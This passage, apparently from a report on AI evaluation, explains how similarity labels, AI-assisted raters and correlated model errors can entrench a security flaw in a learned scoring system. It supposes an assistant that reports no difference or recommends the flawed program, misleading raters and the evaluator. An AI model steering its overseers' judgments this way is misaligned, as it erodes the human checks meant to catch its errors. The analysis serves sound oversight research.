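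Similarity judgments could make the blind spot harder to repair. Raters who don't notice the flaw will call the two programs alike and a third program the odd one out. Training then brings the two closer in the internal state as well as in the score, so retraining the final scoring step on a security expert's comparisons may no longer separate them. The penalty in *SIRL* offers some protection because it stops pulling a pair together once the odd one out is far enough away, whereas a tie label penalises any gap in score. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn more broadly that human judgment has flaws that a technical system may do better not to copy.

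An assistant's blind spots can affect the labels. In the earlier example, one rater in ten spotted the flaw, which gave the flawed program a gap of −0.2. If an assistant reports no difference between the programs, and half of the raters who spotted the flaw start choosing at random, the flawed program wins 47.5% of the comparisons. The gap halves to −0.1, and a developer needs four times as many comparisons to detect it. If the assistant recommends the flawed program and raters follow its advice, the evaluator learns to prefer that program.

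A second assistant from another company would catch only some of these errors. In the trial by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Unassisted raters were therefore a more independent check on either model than the other model was. Developers who give every rater an assistant lose that check, and they can no longer compare assisted with unassisted raters to see what the assistant changed.
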